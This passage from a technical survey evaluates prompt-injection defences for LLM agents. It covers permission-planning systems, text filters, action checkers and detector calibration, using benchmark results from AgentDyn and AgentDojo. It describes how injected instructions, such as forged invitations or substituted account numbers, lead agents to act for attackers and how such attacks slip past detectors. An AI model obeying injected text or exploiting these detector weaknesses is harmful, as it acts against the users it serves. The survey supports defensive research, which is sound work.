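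Replanning may not explain the whole drop between the benchmarks. AgentDyn's tasks are also longer, and Li and colleagues attribute Progent's losses mainly to the larger number of tools. A cleaner test would compare tasks that have the same length and tools and differ only in whether the agent can plan them from the request.

### Why CaMeL completed nothing

Li and colleagues attribute CaMeL's score of zero to its fixed program, which they say cannot cope with open-ended tasks. CaMeL may also have lacked suitable policies, without which it could have failed even with a perfect program. In *AutoDojo*, Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of the AgentDyn tests because "it requires extensive suite-specific policies". Li and colleagues ran each defence from its official code, and their description of the setup does not mention new policies for AgentDyn's environments.

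CaMeL's design probably accounts for much of its loss of utility. In the *AutoDojo* tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL used its authors' policies and most tasks did not require replanning, but it still reduced benign utility by 25 to 51 percentage points, depending on the model. These losses also seem inconsistent with Li and colleagues' description of CaMeL's utility on AgentDojo as high.

But a fixed program may not explain a score of exactly zero. In *ActGuard*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured how well plans made at the start of a task matched the path the agent later took. With no attack, the match was only 10 to 16%, depending on the model. If CaMeL's programs had been right even one time in ten, Li and colleagues' twelve models should have completed some of their 720 attempts. The comparison is rough, because CaMeL's program must also handle the arguments of each call, but it suggests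 that blocked calls or errors in the generated code contributed to the zero score. Wang and colleagues note that code blocked by CaMeL may go through repeated repairs.

*ROPE* and *ActGuard* also report that CaMeL completed no AgentDyn tasks. This makes a mistake in one group's setup a less likely explanation, but missing policies could have produced the same result each time. Running CaMeL on AgentDyn with its policy checks switched off would help to show whether they did. If it still completed no tasks, missing policies could not be the main cause. Until someone does this, the score of zero is best read as a result for CaMeL without policies tailored to these tasks.

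### Fixed and widening permissions

These defences all have to choose a set of permitted actions, P. But the actions needed to finish the task, N(r, o), depend on both the user's request, r, and everything the agent will read from outside, o.

If the set of permitted actions P depends only on the request r, it must contain the actions needed, N(r, o), for every observation o that might turn up. Otherwise the agent will sometimes be unable to finish. In the rent example, P would have to include reading the inbox, submitting a password and anything else the bank might reasonably ask for. The more actions P permits, the more likely it is to include one that an attacker wants.

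If the permissions P also depend on o, they can start narrow and expand when the bank replies. But the attacker may have written part of o. A forged notice in an email could claim that the bank needs another step, and the model that updates the permissions would have to recognise the forgery. The defence then relies on a model's judgement of hostile text, which system-level defences are supposed to avoid.

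AgentDyn shows some of the drawbacks of each choice. Tool Filter and CaMeL, which fix permissions at the start, never let more than 6.2% of attacks succeed but left the agent almost useless. Progent and DRIFT, which can relax their limits, preserved more utility with most models but let more attacks through with some of them. With Qwen3-Coder, another open-weight model, Progent reduced attack success only from 14.6% to 11.2% while lowering benign utility by about a third, from 18.3% to 11.7%.

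Benchmarks with few replanning tasks hide this dilemma. *PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) presents a defence with fixed permissions, in which an isolated planner derives a set of valid actions from the user's instructions alone. On InjecAgent, the defence reduced attack success from 72.8% to zero, with a false positive rate of 1.49%. However, InjecAgent's user tasks take a single step, so they do not test whether the planner would allow a step that the agent discovers later.

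### Plans with branches

A planner could allow for common surprises. The plan for the rent might include a condition that if the bank asks for a one-time password, the agent fetches it from the inbox and submits it. A forged notice could trigger this branch, but the attacker would gain little, because the branch only lets the agent read the inbox and give a code to the bank. CaMeL's programs could in principle include such conditions too.

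This should work well for surprises that happen often and always have the same solution. AgentDyn's other surprises are more varied, including conflicting versions of a repository, missing folders, invitation links, and a discount that requires filling in a form. If each of seven steps had three possible continuations, a complete plan would have to cover 3^7, or 2,187, paths. Many paths would share branches, but the planner would still have to anticipate every branch.

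In *ActGuard*, Wang and colleagues found that predicting one step at a time worked much better than planning the whole task. A short list of likely next tools was right about 59 to 72% of the time when there was no attack. If errors were independent, predictions with that accuracy would be right seven times in a row only about 2 to 10% of the time. Even a planner that is reasonably good at each step could therefore produce complete plans that match as poorly as these did.

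Branches in the plan do not help when the user delegates the whole action. If the user asks the agent to follow John's instructions, the planner has that request but not the instructions, so the only branch that could cover them is one that permits whatever John might ask for.

### Asking the user

An agent could instead stop and ask for permission when it discovers a new step. Li and colleagues found that agents often did this on AgentDyn, including when they needed a one-time password. The benchmark has no user to reply, so the agents halted and failed the task. The researchers therefore added an instruction to complete every task without asking for confirmation. This let them measure whether agents could do the work, but the scores do not measure how well a defence would perform with a user available to approve steps.

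In the rent example, there is a good case for having the agent ask the user to type in the one-time password. The bank sends the password to check that the account holder approves the payment, and an agent that reads the inbox can pass this check without the account holder knowing. If the user typed it in, the agent would not need access to the inbox and the bank's check would still work.

For most other steps, questions are more of a burden. If a defence asked the user whenever the agent chose a tool outside the list of likely next tools, it would ask on roughly 28 to 41% of steps at the accuracy Wang and colleagues measured, or two to three times in a seven-step task. Asking only about calls that change something would reduce the number. Users also have to judge a request from what the agent tells them, which an attacker may have influenced. *AutoDojo*, by Ma and colleagues, cites *ASPI*,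 a 2026 study by Sehwag and colleagues, which found that putting an agent into a clarification-seeking state makes it much more vulnerable to injection.

### Tracking origins

ROPE comes closest to avoiding the dilemma. In the notation above, its permissions depend on r and on the part of o that comes from authenticated sources the user named or from the user's own records. An attacker who can write only in the rest of o cannot widen those permissions. The agent can discover new steps, as long as the sensitive arguments come from acceptable sources.

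The benefit is clearest when the user names an action but leaves the agent to find a value, as with Lily's address. On such tasks in AgentDyn, averaged over four models, ROPE had a benign utility of 44.2% and an attack success rate of 0.6%. DRIFT, the best of the other defences with low attack success, had a utility of 24.2%. When the user delegated the action itself, every defence did poorly, but so did undefended agents. None of the four models completed three of the eight tasks of this kind.

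Defences that track the origin of data can still have low utility. PFI, another of these defences, hides untrusted content from the model that plans the agent's actions. With PFI, an agent running GPT-4o-mini completed 15.0% of AgentDyn tasks. In one log in *ROPE*, with no attacker involved, a user asked the agent to send access keys to Alice Miller, whose address was in the inbox. PFI hid the address, so the model made one up and the keys went to the wrong place.

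ROPE's guarantee also has limits. Its developers prove that a value found only in text an attacker could have written will never reach an argument with a source rule. The proof assumes that the platform labels sources correctly and that the list of sensitive arguments is complete. It also requires any value written into a trusted record to come from the platform or pass a check at least as strict as the checks that later rely on that record. Otherwise, an allowed call could write the attacker's value into the user's records, and a later call could take it from there.

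Even then, an injection could steer the agent towards the wrong choice among acceptable values, such as paying one known contact instead of another. The guarantee does not cover arguments without a source rule. ROPE can also block legitimate values. For example, if the agent correctly adds up two invoices, a source rule on the amount would reject the total unless it appears in trusted text.

The December bill is a harder case than the rent because the payee's account number is in a file. Anyone may have written in that file, so ROPE treats all of it as untrusted, even if the user named the file, unless it can trace the contents to an authenticated identity. A rule that accepts transaction records can allow the payment if the payee is already in the user's history. If this is the first bill from a new supplier, a source rule on the payee would block it. The rule would also block a payment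 to an account number substituted by an attacker, because ROPE cannot distinguish the supplier's number from the attacker's by origin alone.

### Checking unexpected steps

In ActGuard, a later design from another group, the agent chooses an action at each step and predicts one to three tools that it is likely to use next. If its next call uses a different tool, ActGuard looks for the text that caused the change.

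It first retrieves the five passages from earlier tool outputs that are most closely related to the call, then hides each in turn. Let ℓ(f) be the log-probability per token that a small language model gives to tool name f after the full history, and ℓ_s(f) the same quantity with passage s hidden. "Chosen" is the tool in the agent's call and "expected" is the most probable tool on the list of predictions. The score for a passage is:

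Δ(s) = [ℓ(chosen) − ℓ_s(chosen)] − [ℓ(expected) − ℓ_s(expected)]

A positive score means the passage made the agent's chosen tool more likely relative to the expected one. ActGuard sends such passages to a verifier, a language model that decides whether they contain an injection. If they do, ActGuard hides them and the agent chooses again. Otherwise the tool call goes ahead.

In the rent example, the agent might have expected to check the balance after the payment, but it then tries to read the inbox. Hiding the bank's reply would make the agent much less likely to read the inbox, so the reply would get a positive score. If the verifier classifies the reply as a normal request from the bank, the agent can fetch the password.

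An attacker may also change only an argument, such as the account number, without changing which tool the agent chooses. ActGuard therefore traces arguments back to the passages they resemble and sends those passages to the verifier as well. This was its most important check. When Wang and colleagues removed it, attack success in AgentDyn's daily-life environment rose from 3.0% to 24.5%.

On AgentDyn as a whole, ActGuard had 47.5% utility under attack and a 2.1% attack success rate. DRIFT had 19.1% and 3.6%, and the undefended agent had 35.4% and 51.1%. The results table lists DeepSeek-v4-Flash as the model, but the undefended figures match those in *AutoDojo* for GPT-4o-mini, so they probably come from GPT-4o-mini. ActGuard's developers reported these results, which are good enough to be worth testing independently.

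ActGuard is this flexible because it lacks the firm limits of a system-level defence. It permits any action unless the verifier flags an injection, and its predictions of likely tools come from a model that has read the same outside content as the agent. Its utility therefore depends on how well the verifier distinguishes injections from helpful instructions. With GPT-5-mini as the verifier, 87.5% of the passages marked as injections were injections. With GPT-4o-mini, only 69.0% were, and utility under attack fell from 47.5% to 24.0%, well below the undefended agent's.

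## Outside instructions that the agent should follow

A filter has to tell injections from helpful instructions, as ActGuard's verifier must. Helpful instructions are those in outside content that the agent must follow to finish the user's task, such as a bank's request for a one-time password. The agent cannot finish the task if the filter removes such an instruction, but it may act for the attacker if the filter lets through an injection that looks like one.

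Some of AgentDyn's helpful instructions are not phrased as instructions. A failed download may produce only a message that the parent folder does not exist, and the agent has to infer that it should create one. When two versions of a code repository conflict, GitHub's message lists two options, fetching the latest version first or overwriting it. Overwriting could destroy a colleague's changes, so even a genuine instruction can require judgement.

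### The same words can be helpful or hostile

Suppose a user asks an agent to join a colleague's repository, and an email arrives that says "To accept this invitation, please click the link below." If GitHub sent the email because the colleague had just invited the user, the agent should click. But a stranger could copy the email word for word and link to a different page, so the agent can't tell from the wording alone whether to click.

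Where a sentence appears can matter just as much. On a shop's checkout page, "Please log in first" is a request from the shop, but in a customer review, anyone could have written it, and a link beside it might lead to a page that collects passwords. Li and colleagues point out that text in the official parts of a page is generally more reliable than text in a review section. The page's HTML often shows which part a sentence is in, but a tool that returns plain text, as most of AgentDojo's tools do, loses this information.

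Sometimes only the user's request determines whether the agent should follow an outside instruction. In the AgentDyn task where the user tells the agent to follow John's emailed instructions, the agent should do what the email says. If the user asked only for a summary of the morning's email, the agent should report what John wants without changing the repository, even though the sender, place and wording of the instructions would be the same.

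A classifier that reads only the text cannot tell a genuine instruction from an injection with the same wording, however well trained it is. Suppose 1,000 emails contain the same invitation sentence and ten of them are forged. The classifier gives every copy of the sentence the same score, so it either removes them all, which blocks 990 genuine invitations, or removes none, which lets in ten attacks. More generally, if a share π of the texts that look identical to the classifier are injections, it will misclassify at least the smaller of π and 1 − π of them. Extra information helps if it splits those texts into groups in which nearly all or nearly none are injections.

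Wording can still help a defence detect clumsy attacks. AgentDojo's generic injection, for instance, does not resemble anything a bank or shop would normally write. Wording is less reliable when attackers can make their text look like a legitimate message.

An agent may also be right to ignore some of AgentDyn's helpful instructions. In one, a friend recommends a discount site and suggests entering the email address of the user's shopping account. In another, a friend emails her username and password and asks the user to buy a light bulb through her account. The link in the GitHub invitation leads to a made-up domain, not GitHub's own. Many companies train their staff to distrust messages like these, so a filter that removed them would score lower on AgentDyn but might be right in an office. Some of the over-defence that AgentDyn measures may therefore be reasonable caution. Such caution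 cannot explain a filter that blocks nearly every task, because many of the other helpful instructions are as ordinary as a note that an invoice is attached.

### How filters remove text

PIGuard, PromptGuard and ProtectAI's detector are all versions of DeBERTa, a language model that analyses text but does not write it, fine-tuned to detect injections. According to *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026), ProtectAI's detector gives a text a risk score and rejects the text if the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more injections but also removes more legitimate content.

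The developer must also decide what happens when the detector rejects a text. The software can stop the whole run, as it did when Debenedetti and colleagues tested ProtectAI's detector on AgentDojo. It can discard the tool output and let the agent continue. Or it can split the output into sentences, score each one and discard only those that reach the threshold.

Other filters, such as PromptArmor, use a language model to produce a clean version of the tool output. DataFilter is a model fine-tuned for this job. According to Ma and colleagues in *AutoDojo*, it reads the user's request and the tool output, then returns the output without any injected instruction.

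Because DataFilter reads the user's request, it could in principle keep John's instructions when the user has asked the agent to follow them and remove them otherwise. But a model that rewrites data could introduce errors, and one wrong digit in an account number could send a payment to the wrong person. The filter also reads the attacker's text, so an injection might influence it.

### Three classifiers on AgentDyn

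Li and colleagues tested three classifiers on AgentDyn with the generic injection. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, in per cent.

| Filter | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.33 | 55.52 | 37.80 |
| ProtectAI | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| PIGuard | 10.00 | 1.46 | 1.67 |
| PromptGuard2 | 60.00 | 20.80 | 27.15 |

With ProtectAI's detector, none of the twelve models completed more than one of the 60 tasks when there was no attack. PIGuard did a little better, but even the best model, GPT-5-mini, completed only 18.3% of them. The low attack success rates with these detectors are therefore not very impressive, since an agent that cannot read most of its tool outputs will not see most injections either.

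Li and colleagues attribute the lost utility to the classifiers' limited ability to tell helpful instructions from injections. This probably explains only part of the loss, because classifiers also reject text that contains no instruction. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) gives an example from AgentDojo in which a user asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns "Password updated", and PIGuard gives this harmless confirmation a risk score of 1.00.

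The *AutoDojo* results suggest that a filter can also reduce utility when the data contains few helpful instructions. AgentDojo has few, but PIGuard still reduced DeepSeek-v4-Flash's benign utility in the Travel environment from 80% to 5%. With the same filter, the model completed every task in Banking. Something in the travel data other than a large number of helpful instructions seems to have triggered the classifier.

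A filter's errors do more damage in longer tasks. Suppose a filter wrongly discards one output in five, the agent needs every output, and the errors are independent. A task with seven outputs, about the average number of steps in AgentDyn, would then keep all of them 21% of the time (0.8^7). A task with three and a half, about the average in AgentDojo, would do so 46% of the time. Some of the difference between the two benchmarks could therefore come from task length alone. To measure the effect of helpful instructions separately, a tester could exempt only the passages containing them from the filter and see how much utility returned.

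### Why PromptGuard2 fails under attack

PromptGuard2 rarely interferes with tasks when there is no attack. GPT-4o completed four more tasks with it than without it, a difference that may be due to chance. But under attack, utility falls from 55.5% to 20.8%, and more than a quarter of attacks still succeed.

Li and colleagues explain that when PromptGuard2 detects an injection, the software discards the entire tool output, which often contains information the agent needs. Suppose an agent is fetching a one-time password from an inbox that also contains an attacker's email. If one tool output holds both messages, discarding it removes the password along with the injection. If PromptGuard2 misses the injection, the agent gets the password but may also obey the attacker. Lost utility and successful attacks can therefore come largely from different runs.

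The results for the three environments fit this explanation. Each cell shows GPT-4o's result without a filter, then with PromptGuard2, in per cent.

| Environment | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 48.9 → 6.1 | 25.0 → 9.4 |
| GitHub | 66.7 → 17.8 | 18.9 → 10.0 |
| Daily life | 51.0 → 38.5 | 69.5 → 62.0 |

In the daily-life environment, the filter changed both figures relatively little, probably because it missed most of the injections. In the other two environments, it stopped many of the attacks that would have succeeded but also prevented the agent from finishing most of the user's tasks.

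When a filter detects an injection and discards the output, it can harm the user's task, but it improves security only if the agent would have obeyed the injection. Across AgentDyn, PromptGuard2 lowered GPT-4o's attack success rate by 10.7 percentage points and its utility under attack by 34.7 points, so the agent lost about three user tasks for every attack the filter prevented.

This trade-off is even worse for a model that already resists the attack. Without a filter, Claude-Sonnet-4.5 carried out the attacker's goal in only 0.9% of cases and completed 70.7% of user tasks under attack. PromptGuard2 reduced the attack success rate to 0.7% but cut task completion under attack to 41.4%. In the GitHub environment, task completion fell from 73.3% to 6.7%. The filter might be more useful against an injection that this model does not resist, if the filter could detect it. Even then, an attacker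 who only wanted to disrupt the agent's work could plant an injection that the filter was sure to catch.

### Removing only some sentences

An obvious improvement is to discard only the suspicious sentences. Ma and colleagues did this with the same three classifiers, though they call Meta's just PromptGuard. The table compares their results on AgentDyn with those of Li and colleagues. Both groups used GPT-4o-mini and the generic injection. Each cell shows benign utility, utility under attack and attack success rate, as percentages.

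| Filter | Whole outputs (Li and colleagues) | Sentences (Ma and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 / 35.7 / 50.0 | 46.7 / 35.4 / 51.1 |
| ProtectAI | 1.7 / 0.9 / 1.4 | 1.7 / 2.3 / 8.2 |
| PIGuard | 16.7 / 3.3 / 1.3 | 25.0 / 25.4 / 6.6 |
| PromptGuard2 | 30.0 / 13.7 / 28.5 | 41.7 / 37.3 / 45.9 |

The results without a filter differ slightly because Li and colleagues weight the three environments equally, whereas Ma and colleagues weight every test case equally. The results otherwise agree, so the groups started from comparable agents and attacks. The comparison is still not a controlled experiment, because the groups may have used different thresholds or versions of the classifiers.

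The most striking change with PIGuard is in utility under attack, which rose from 3.3% to 25.4%. Neither chance nor the weighting can explain a rise this large, but it is consistent with the agent keeping more of the data around an injection. The difference in PIGuard's benign utility is less certain because it is only five tasks out of 60.

Attack success also rose with all three classifiers. With PromptGuard2, it reached 45.9%, so the filter gave the agent little protection. A sentence may look less suspicious on its own than as part of a longer injection, and removing part of an injection can leave enough for the agent to follow. The results fit both explanations but do not distinguish between them.

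Removing sentences rather than larger passages did not improve benign utility with ProtectAI's detector. The agent completed one task out of 60 either way, so the detector's main problem on AgentDyn must be that it rejects too much ordinary text.

The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash are harder to compare. With PIGuard, its benign utility was 5.0% when sentences were removed and 8.3% when whole outputs were discarded, a difference of only two tasks. With ProtectAI's detector, it was 1.7% in both cases. The groups also obtained different results for this model without any filter, with benign utilities of 36.7% and 30.0% and attack success rates of 52.0% and 37.6%, so something besides the unit of removal must have differed between their set-ups. The results for the two models suggest that sentence removal preserves utility under attack, but they do not show that it reliably solves over-defence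 when there is no attack. A proper test would keep the agent, classifier and threshold the same and change only what the software removes.

Splitting text into sentences also works poorly on bills, tables and forms, which contain few full stops. When Ma and colleagues examined how PIGuard screened the December bill with the generic injection inside it, they found that the filter had removed the bill's own text along with most of the injection, probably because the splitter had joined the lines of the bill to the beginning of the injection. The agent received only a harmless remnant of the attacker's message, so the attack failed, but the agent could not pay the bill either.

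DataFilter avoids this problem because it does not have to remove whole sentences. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, benign utility was 41.7% and utility under attack was 33.0%, both close to the figures without a filter, while attack success fell from 51.1% to 21.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, benign utility fell only from 36.7% to 33.3%, and attack success fell from 52.0% to 26.4%. DataFilter causes much less over-defence than PIGuard but lets through three to four times as many attacks, even before an attacker adapts to it.

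### Giving the filter more context

The examples of the invitation, the checkout page and John's email suggest that a filter should use more than the text it classifies. Its input could also include the user's request, the source of the text and the content around it.

*AlignSentinel* (2026) proposes sorting text into three classes based on the user's request. Text is misaligned if it contains an instruction that tries to override or redirect the intended task, and aligned if its instruction is consistent with the task. The third class is text with no relevant instruction. The paper notes that detectors with only two classes, harmless and malicious, often reject aligned instructions. With three classes, a filter could keep the bank's request for a password because it helps complete the payment the user asked for.

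But a well-made attack can also appear consistent with the user's request. If the user wants to join a repository, a forged invitation is just as relevant as a genuine one. If the user wants to pay a bill, a false account number on the bill fits the task. Knowing the request helps a filter detect attacks that change the task, but helps much less with attacks that imitate a necessary step.

In those cases, the source matters more. The filter could check whether GitHub sent the invitation, or the agent could look for a pending invitation in the user's GitHub account. A familiar name or address in the text is weaker evidence, because an attacker may be able to forge it. Li and colleagues did not report how well filters or agents perform without AgentDyn's cues about trustworthy senders, so their results do not show how much those cues help.

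Sentence-level filters miss context because they score each sentence alone, without the sender's address at the top of an email or the heading that marks a customer review. A better filter would assess each sentence using the whole output and the user's request, then remove as little as possible. DataFilter works similarly, and its high utility on AgentDyn is encouraging. But it differs from the classifiers in its model and training as well as its access to the request, so context alone may not explain the improvement.

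*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026), by Buzhao Liu, Xinhang Ma and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, instead uses a classifier that takes context into account. Ma and Vorobeychik also worked on *AutoDojo*, which cites this detector among lightweight classifiers but does not test it. Testing the classifier on AgentDyn with and without context would help to show whether context reduces over-defence.

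### Checking the action instead of the text

*StepGuard* instead lets the agent read everything and uses a model to check each proposed tool call before the software carries it out. The model receives the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, the task history and the proposed call. It can approve a call even if the history contains an injection, as long as the agent is not acting on that injection. An agent could therefore fetch a one-time password from an inbox that also contained an attacker's email.

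StepGuard used generated training examples that share the same history up to a risky step and then diverge. In one version, the agent takes an unsafe action, while in others it refuses or finds a safe way to continue. The training data also included legitimate uses of the same tools so that the model would not learn to treat every payment or file transfer as dangerous.

The developers tested StepGuard on agents running Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model. On AgentDyn, it reduced attack success from 21.2% to 9.3% and utility from 73.3% to 66.7%, a loss of four tasks out of 60. On AgentDojo, it reduced attack success from 25.1% to 1.2%, and utility rose from 89.7% to 90.7%. The paper's summary reports an average utility loss of 2.8 percentage points across the two benchmarks, which makes the loss on AgentDyn look smaller than it was.

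StepGuard also offers some evidence about what reduces over-defence. It is trained from Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model. Without that training, Qwen3-4B used as a guard reduced attack success on AgentDyn to 15.7% and left utility at 70.0%, so asking a small model to judge actions in context provided some protection with little loss of utility. Training on examples followed by standard reinforcement learning reduced attack success to 9.0% but lowered utility to 60.0%. StepGuard's training method instead gives more weight to whichever kind of action, safe or unsafe, the model is judging less accurately. This raised utility to 66.7% and increased attack success by only 0.3 percentage points.

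These results are much better than those of the three classifiers, although the comparison is rough because the agents used different models. The paper reports utility only on benign tasks, so it does not show how often an agent finishes the user's task after StepGuard blocks a call. StepGuard's developers also did not test it against adaptive attackers. To stop a forged invitation, StepGuard would still have to recognise from the context that the link was not genuine.

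## Detectors on unfamiliar data and rare attacks

A filter depends on a detector, a model that scores how likely each text is to be an attack. Developers train the detector on collected examples, but an agent may pass it a legal judgment, a page of source code or a tool's reply in a format none of those examples had. This difference between the data used to develop a defence and the data it processes in use is called distribution shift. Attacks also make up a much smaller share of real content than of a test set, so most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its error rate is low.

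### How testers score a detector

The detection rate is the share of attacks that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Both depend on the detector's threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) covers all thresholds at once. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and ranking every attack above every harmless text gives 1.

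A detector is calibrated if its scores are accurate as probabilities, so that about 80 of every 100 texts it scores at 0.8 are attacks. A detector can rank every attack above every harmless text without being calibrated. If it gave every attack 0.02 and every harmless text 0.01, it would have an AUC of 1 but would flag nothing at a threshold of 0.5.

Developers often estimate a detector's performance by cross-validation. They shuffle all their examples, divide them into perhaps five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, then repeat until each part has been the test set. The test texts are new to the detector, but they come from the same datasets as the training texts. This is a problem because many datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text. If every business email in the collection is harmless and every role-play prompt is an attack, a detector can score almost perfectly by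 distinguishing emails from role-play, but it may then miss an injection in an email.

### Holding out whole datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures this effect using 18 public datasets, which together contain 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin, who works at the security vendor Zenity, trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations as it read each text. One test used ordinary cross-validation. The other trained the classifiers on all but one dataset and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. Two closely related datasets were merged for this test.

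With Llama-3.1-8B as the language model, AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on held-out datasets. Across four models, AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 points higher in cross-validation than on held-out datasets, on a scale where a perfect AUC is 100. The next table shows the Llama classifier's percentage accuracy on six datasets. The two columns use somewhat different samples from each dataset.

| Dataset | Other texts from it in training | Whole dataset held out |
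|---|---|---|
| Enron (harmless business emails) | 99.2 | 82.6 |
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5 | 79.4 |
| Jayavibhav (half attacks) | 94.5 | 69.1 |
| Qualifire (40% attacks) | 95.8 | 77.8 |
| Deepset (37% attacks) | 80.2 | 77.7 |
| SafeGuard (30% attacks) | 97.9 | 96.7 |

The Enron emails are all harmless, so any email the classifier flags is a false positive. It flagged 0.8% of them when it had trained on other Enron emails and 17.4% when it had not. The second rate is more relevant to an operator whose agent reads email.

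Results on the same dataset also varied with the language model. The classifier detected 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B, although its cross-validation AUC was above 0.99 with both models.

Fomin looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, each ideally standing for one concept. Let w_j be the classifier's weight on feature j after training on everything, and w_j^(−i) its weight after training without dataset i. The feature's retention is:

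r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j

A retention below 0.5 means that the feature loses more than half its weight, or changes sign, when some dataset is missing. Fomin calls such features dataset shortcuts. They made up 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama and 44% for Gemma-3-27B, the only two models in this analysis. The cut-off is a choice, and raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the share from 14% to 56%.

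However, shortcuts may not explain the gap. Deleting the 14 shortcuts that Fomin found for Llama changed AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Seven standard remedies, including giving small datasets more weight and training the classifier to discard information about which dataset a text came from, changed the overall result by only −1.75 to +0.7 points. The worst deleted the directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. This raised accuracy on one set of email injections by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4, so some of the information that identifies a dataset probably also helps to identify attacks.

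Two features of Fomin's test may widen the gap. The malicious texts include jailbreaks and requests for harmful information as well as injections, so leaving out a dataset can remove most examples of one kind of attack and give the classifier a partly new task. The overall AUC also pools scores from separately trained classifiers, which lowers it if their scores are on different scales. Neither feature explains the false alarms on Enron, where there were no attacks to recognise and the threshold stayed at 0.5.

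On the same collection of texts, ProtectAI's released detector flagged only 8% of indirect injections and 4.2% of harmless texts, while Deepset's flagged nearly every injection but also 82.4% of harmless texts. When a language model was used as the judge, detection ranged from 11% with 1.4% false positives to 93% with 18.9%, depending on the wording of its instructions.

### New subjects and formats

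Leaving out a dataset changes subject, format and style together. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested some of these changes separately. They trained three detectors on about 27,000 prompts and tested four released ones. Their best detector, a fine-tuned DeBERTa like PIGuard, detected 98.4% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate on new prompts from its training sources.

A change of subject could make a detector miss attacks or flag harmless text. DistilBERT, a smaller model with the same training, detected 99.9% of attacks phrased in medical language but only 43.5% of those phrased in programming terms, so an agent for programmers would have let attacks through. On legal text, it detected 99.2% of attacks but also flagged about a quarter of harmless passages, so an agent for lawyers would have lost legitimate documents. The rate of false alarms on legal text varied widely between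 training runs.

Shire and Kim wrapped prompts in JSON, a text format that many tools return, to imitate tool output. The DeBERTa detector flagged 71.9% of the harmless ones. These came from a set of difficult harmless prompts about security and similar subjects, and the detector flagged 38% of that set without the JSON. The format therefore seems to have nearly doubled the false-positive rate, but the rate for ordinary tool outputs could be much lower than 71.9%.

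Training a detector on harmless texts that look like attacks can reduce false positives on similar texts without helping much on others. Shire and Kim added 419 such prompts, written in the same style as one part of their test set. On that part, the DeBERTa detector's false-positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1%. On security-related prompts from public collections, the rate fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%, with no downward trend across runs with 100 to 419 added prompts. The detector seems to have learned the style of the new examples without learning what separates a discussion of attacks from an attack. Adding examples from the public collections might have helped more, but Shire and Kim did not try this.

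Single words account for some of the false alarms. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, and again with those words removed. Removing the words cut the false-positive rate from 53.9% to 23.8% for ProtectAI's detector and from 11.5% to 1.7% for PromptGuard2. Deepset's detector still flagged 86.7% of the prompts, down from 87.6%, so something else caused most of its false alarms. The paper's summary reports a larger effect, up to 50 points from a single word, but that figure compares two different collections of prompts.

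Li, Yu and colleagues found a similar shortcut in models trained to resist injections. They put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. After StruQ training, Llama 3 refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, up from 0.5% and 4% before the training. Injections in training data often come late in the prompt, so the model may have learned to refuse whatever comes last. In an agent's input, that is usually the newest tool output.

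### Confident mistakes

Operators often set a detector's threshold on clean test data and do not change it afterwards. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested this procedure on ProtectAI's detector and two sizes of PromptGuard2. For each, Biswas chose the threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts in a standard dataset, then applied it to 778 harmless emails and tables and to 210 documents with an injection at the end. The injection inserted a scam or misinformation in 60 of these documents and changed the form of the model's answer in the other 150, for instance by having it reply in another language. The table gives percentages.

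| Detector | Harmless documents flagged | Scam and misinformation injections missed | Answer-changing injections missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 39.7 | 65.0 | 69.3 |
| PromptGuard2, 86 million parameters | 14.5 | 21.7 | 69.3 |
| PromptGuard2, 22 million parameters | 2.7 | 90.0 | 96.7 |

ProtectAI's detector had its false-positive rate rise from 1% to almost 40%, and it still missed about two-thirds of the attacks. Its AUC on these documents was below 0.45, so it ranked them slightly worse than random guessing. The small PromptGuard2 had a low false-positive rate largely because it flagged very little.

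Many of the missed injections succeeded. Biswas gave all 210 injections to two small Qwen models that were summarising the documents, and 41% succeeded against one model and 43% against the other. For ProtectAI's detector and the larger PromptGuard2, the missed injections succeeded about as often as the detected ones. The models had no tools, so the test does not show how often such injections would make an agent take a harmful action.

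Biswas's main claim is that the detectors are almost certain when they miss an attack, giving missed attacks an average attack probability of 1% or less. This is nearly inevitable, because a missed attack is one that scores below the threshold, and all three thresholds were below 0.03. The average score of all attacks is better evidence because it does not depend on the threshold. The larger PromptGuard2 gave the answer-changing injections an average attack probability of about 0.3%, and the scam and misinformation injections about 9%.

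A standard calibration check can miss this when attacks are rare. It groups texts by score, compares each group's average score with its actual share of attacks, and averages the differences. On the scam and misinformation test, the larger PromptGuard2 had an error of 0.062. Only 60 of the 838 documents contained an attack, so a detector that scored every document zero would have had an error of 0.072, which is only slightly higher. That detector's error approaches zero as attacks become rarer, even though it never detects one.

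An operator can fix a detector by moving its threshold only if the detector usually scores injections higher than harmless texts. A language model that Biswas used as a judge missed 80.5% of the answer-changing injections at its original threshold, but its AUC was 0.909, so a lower threshold would have caught many more. ProtectAI's detector ranked texts no better than guessing, so no threshold would have worked well.

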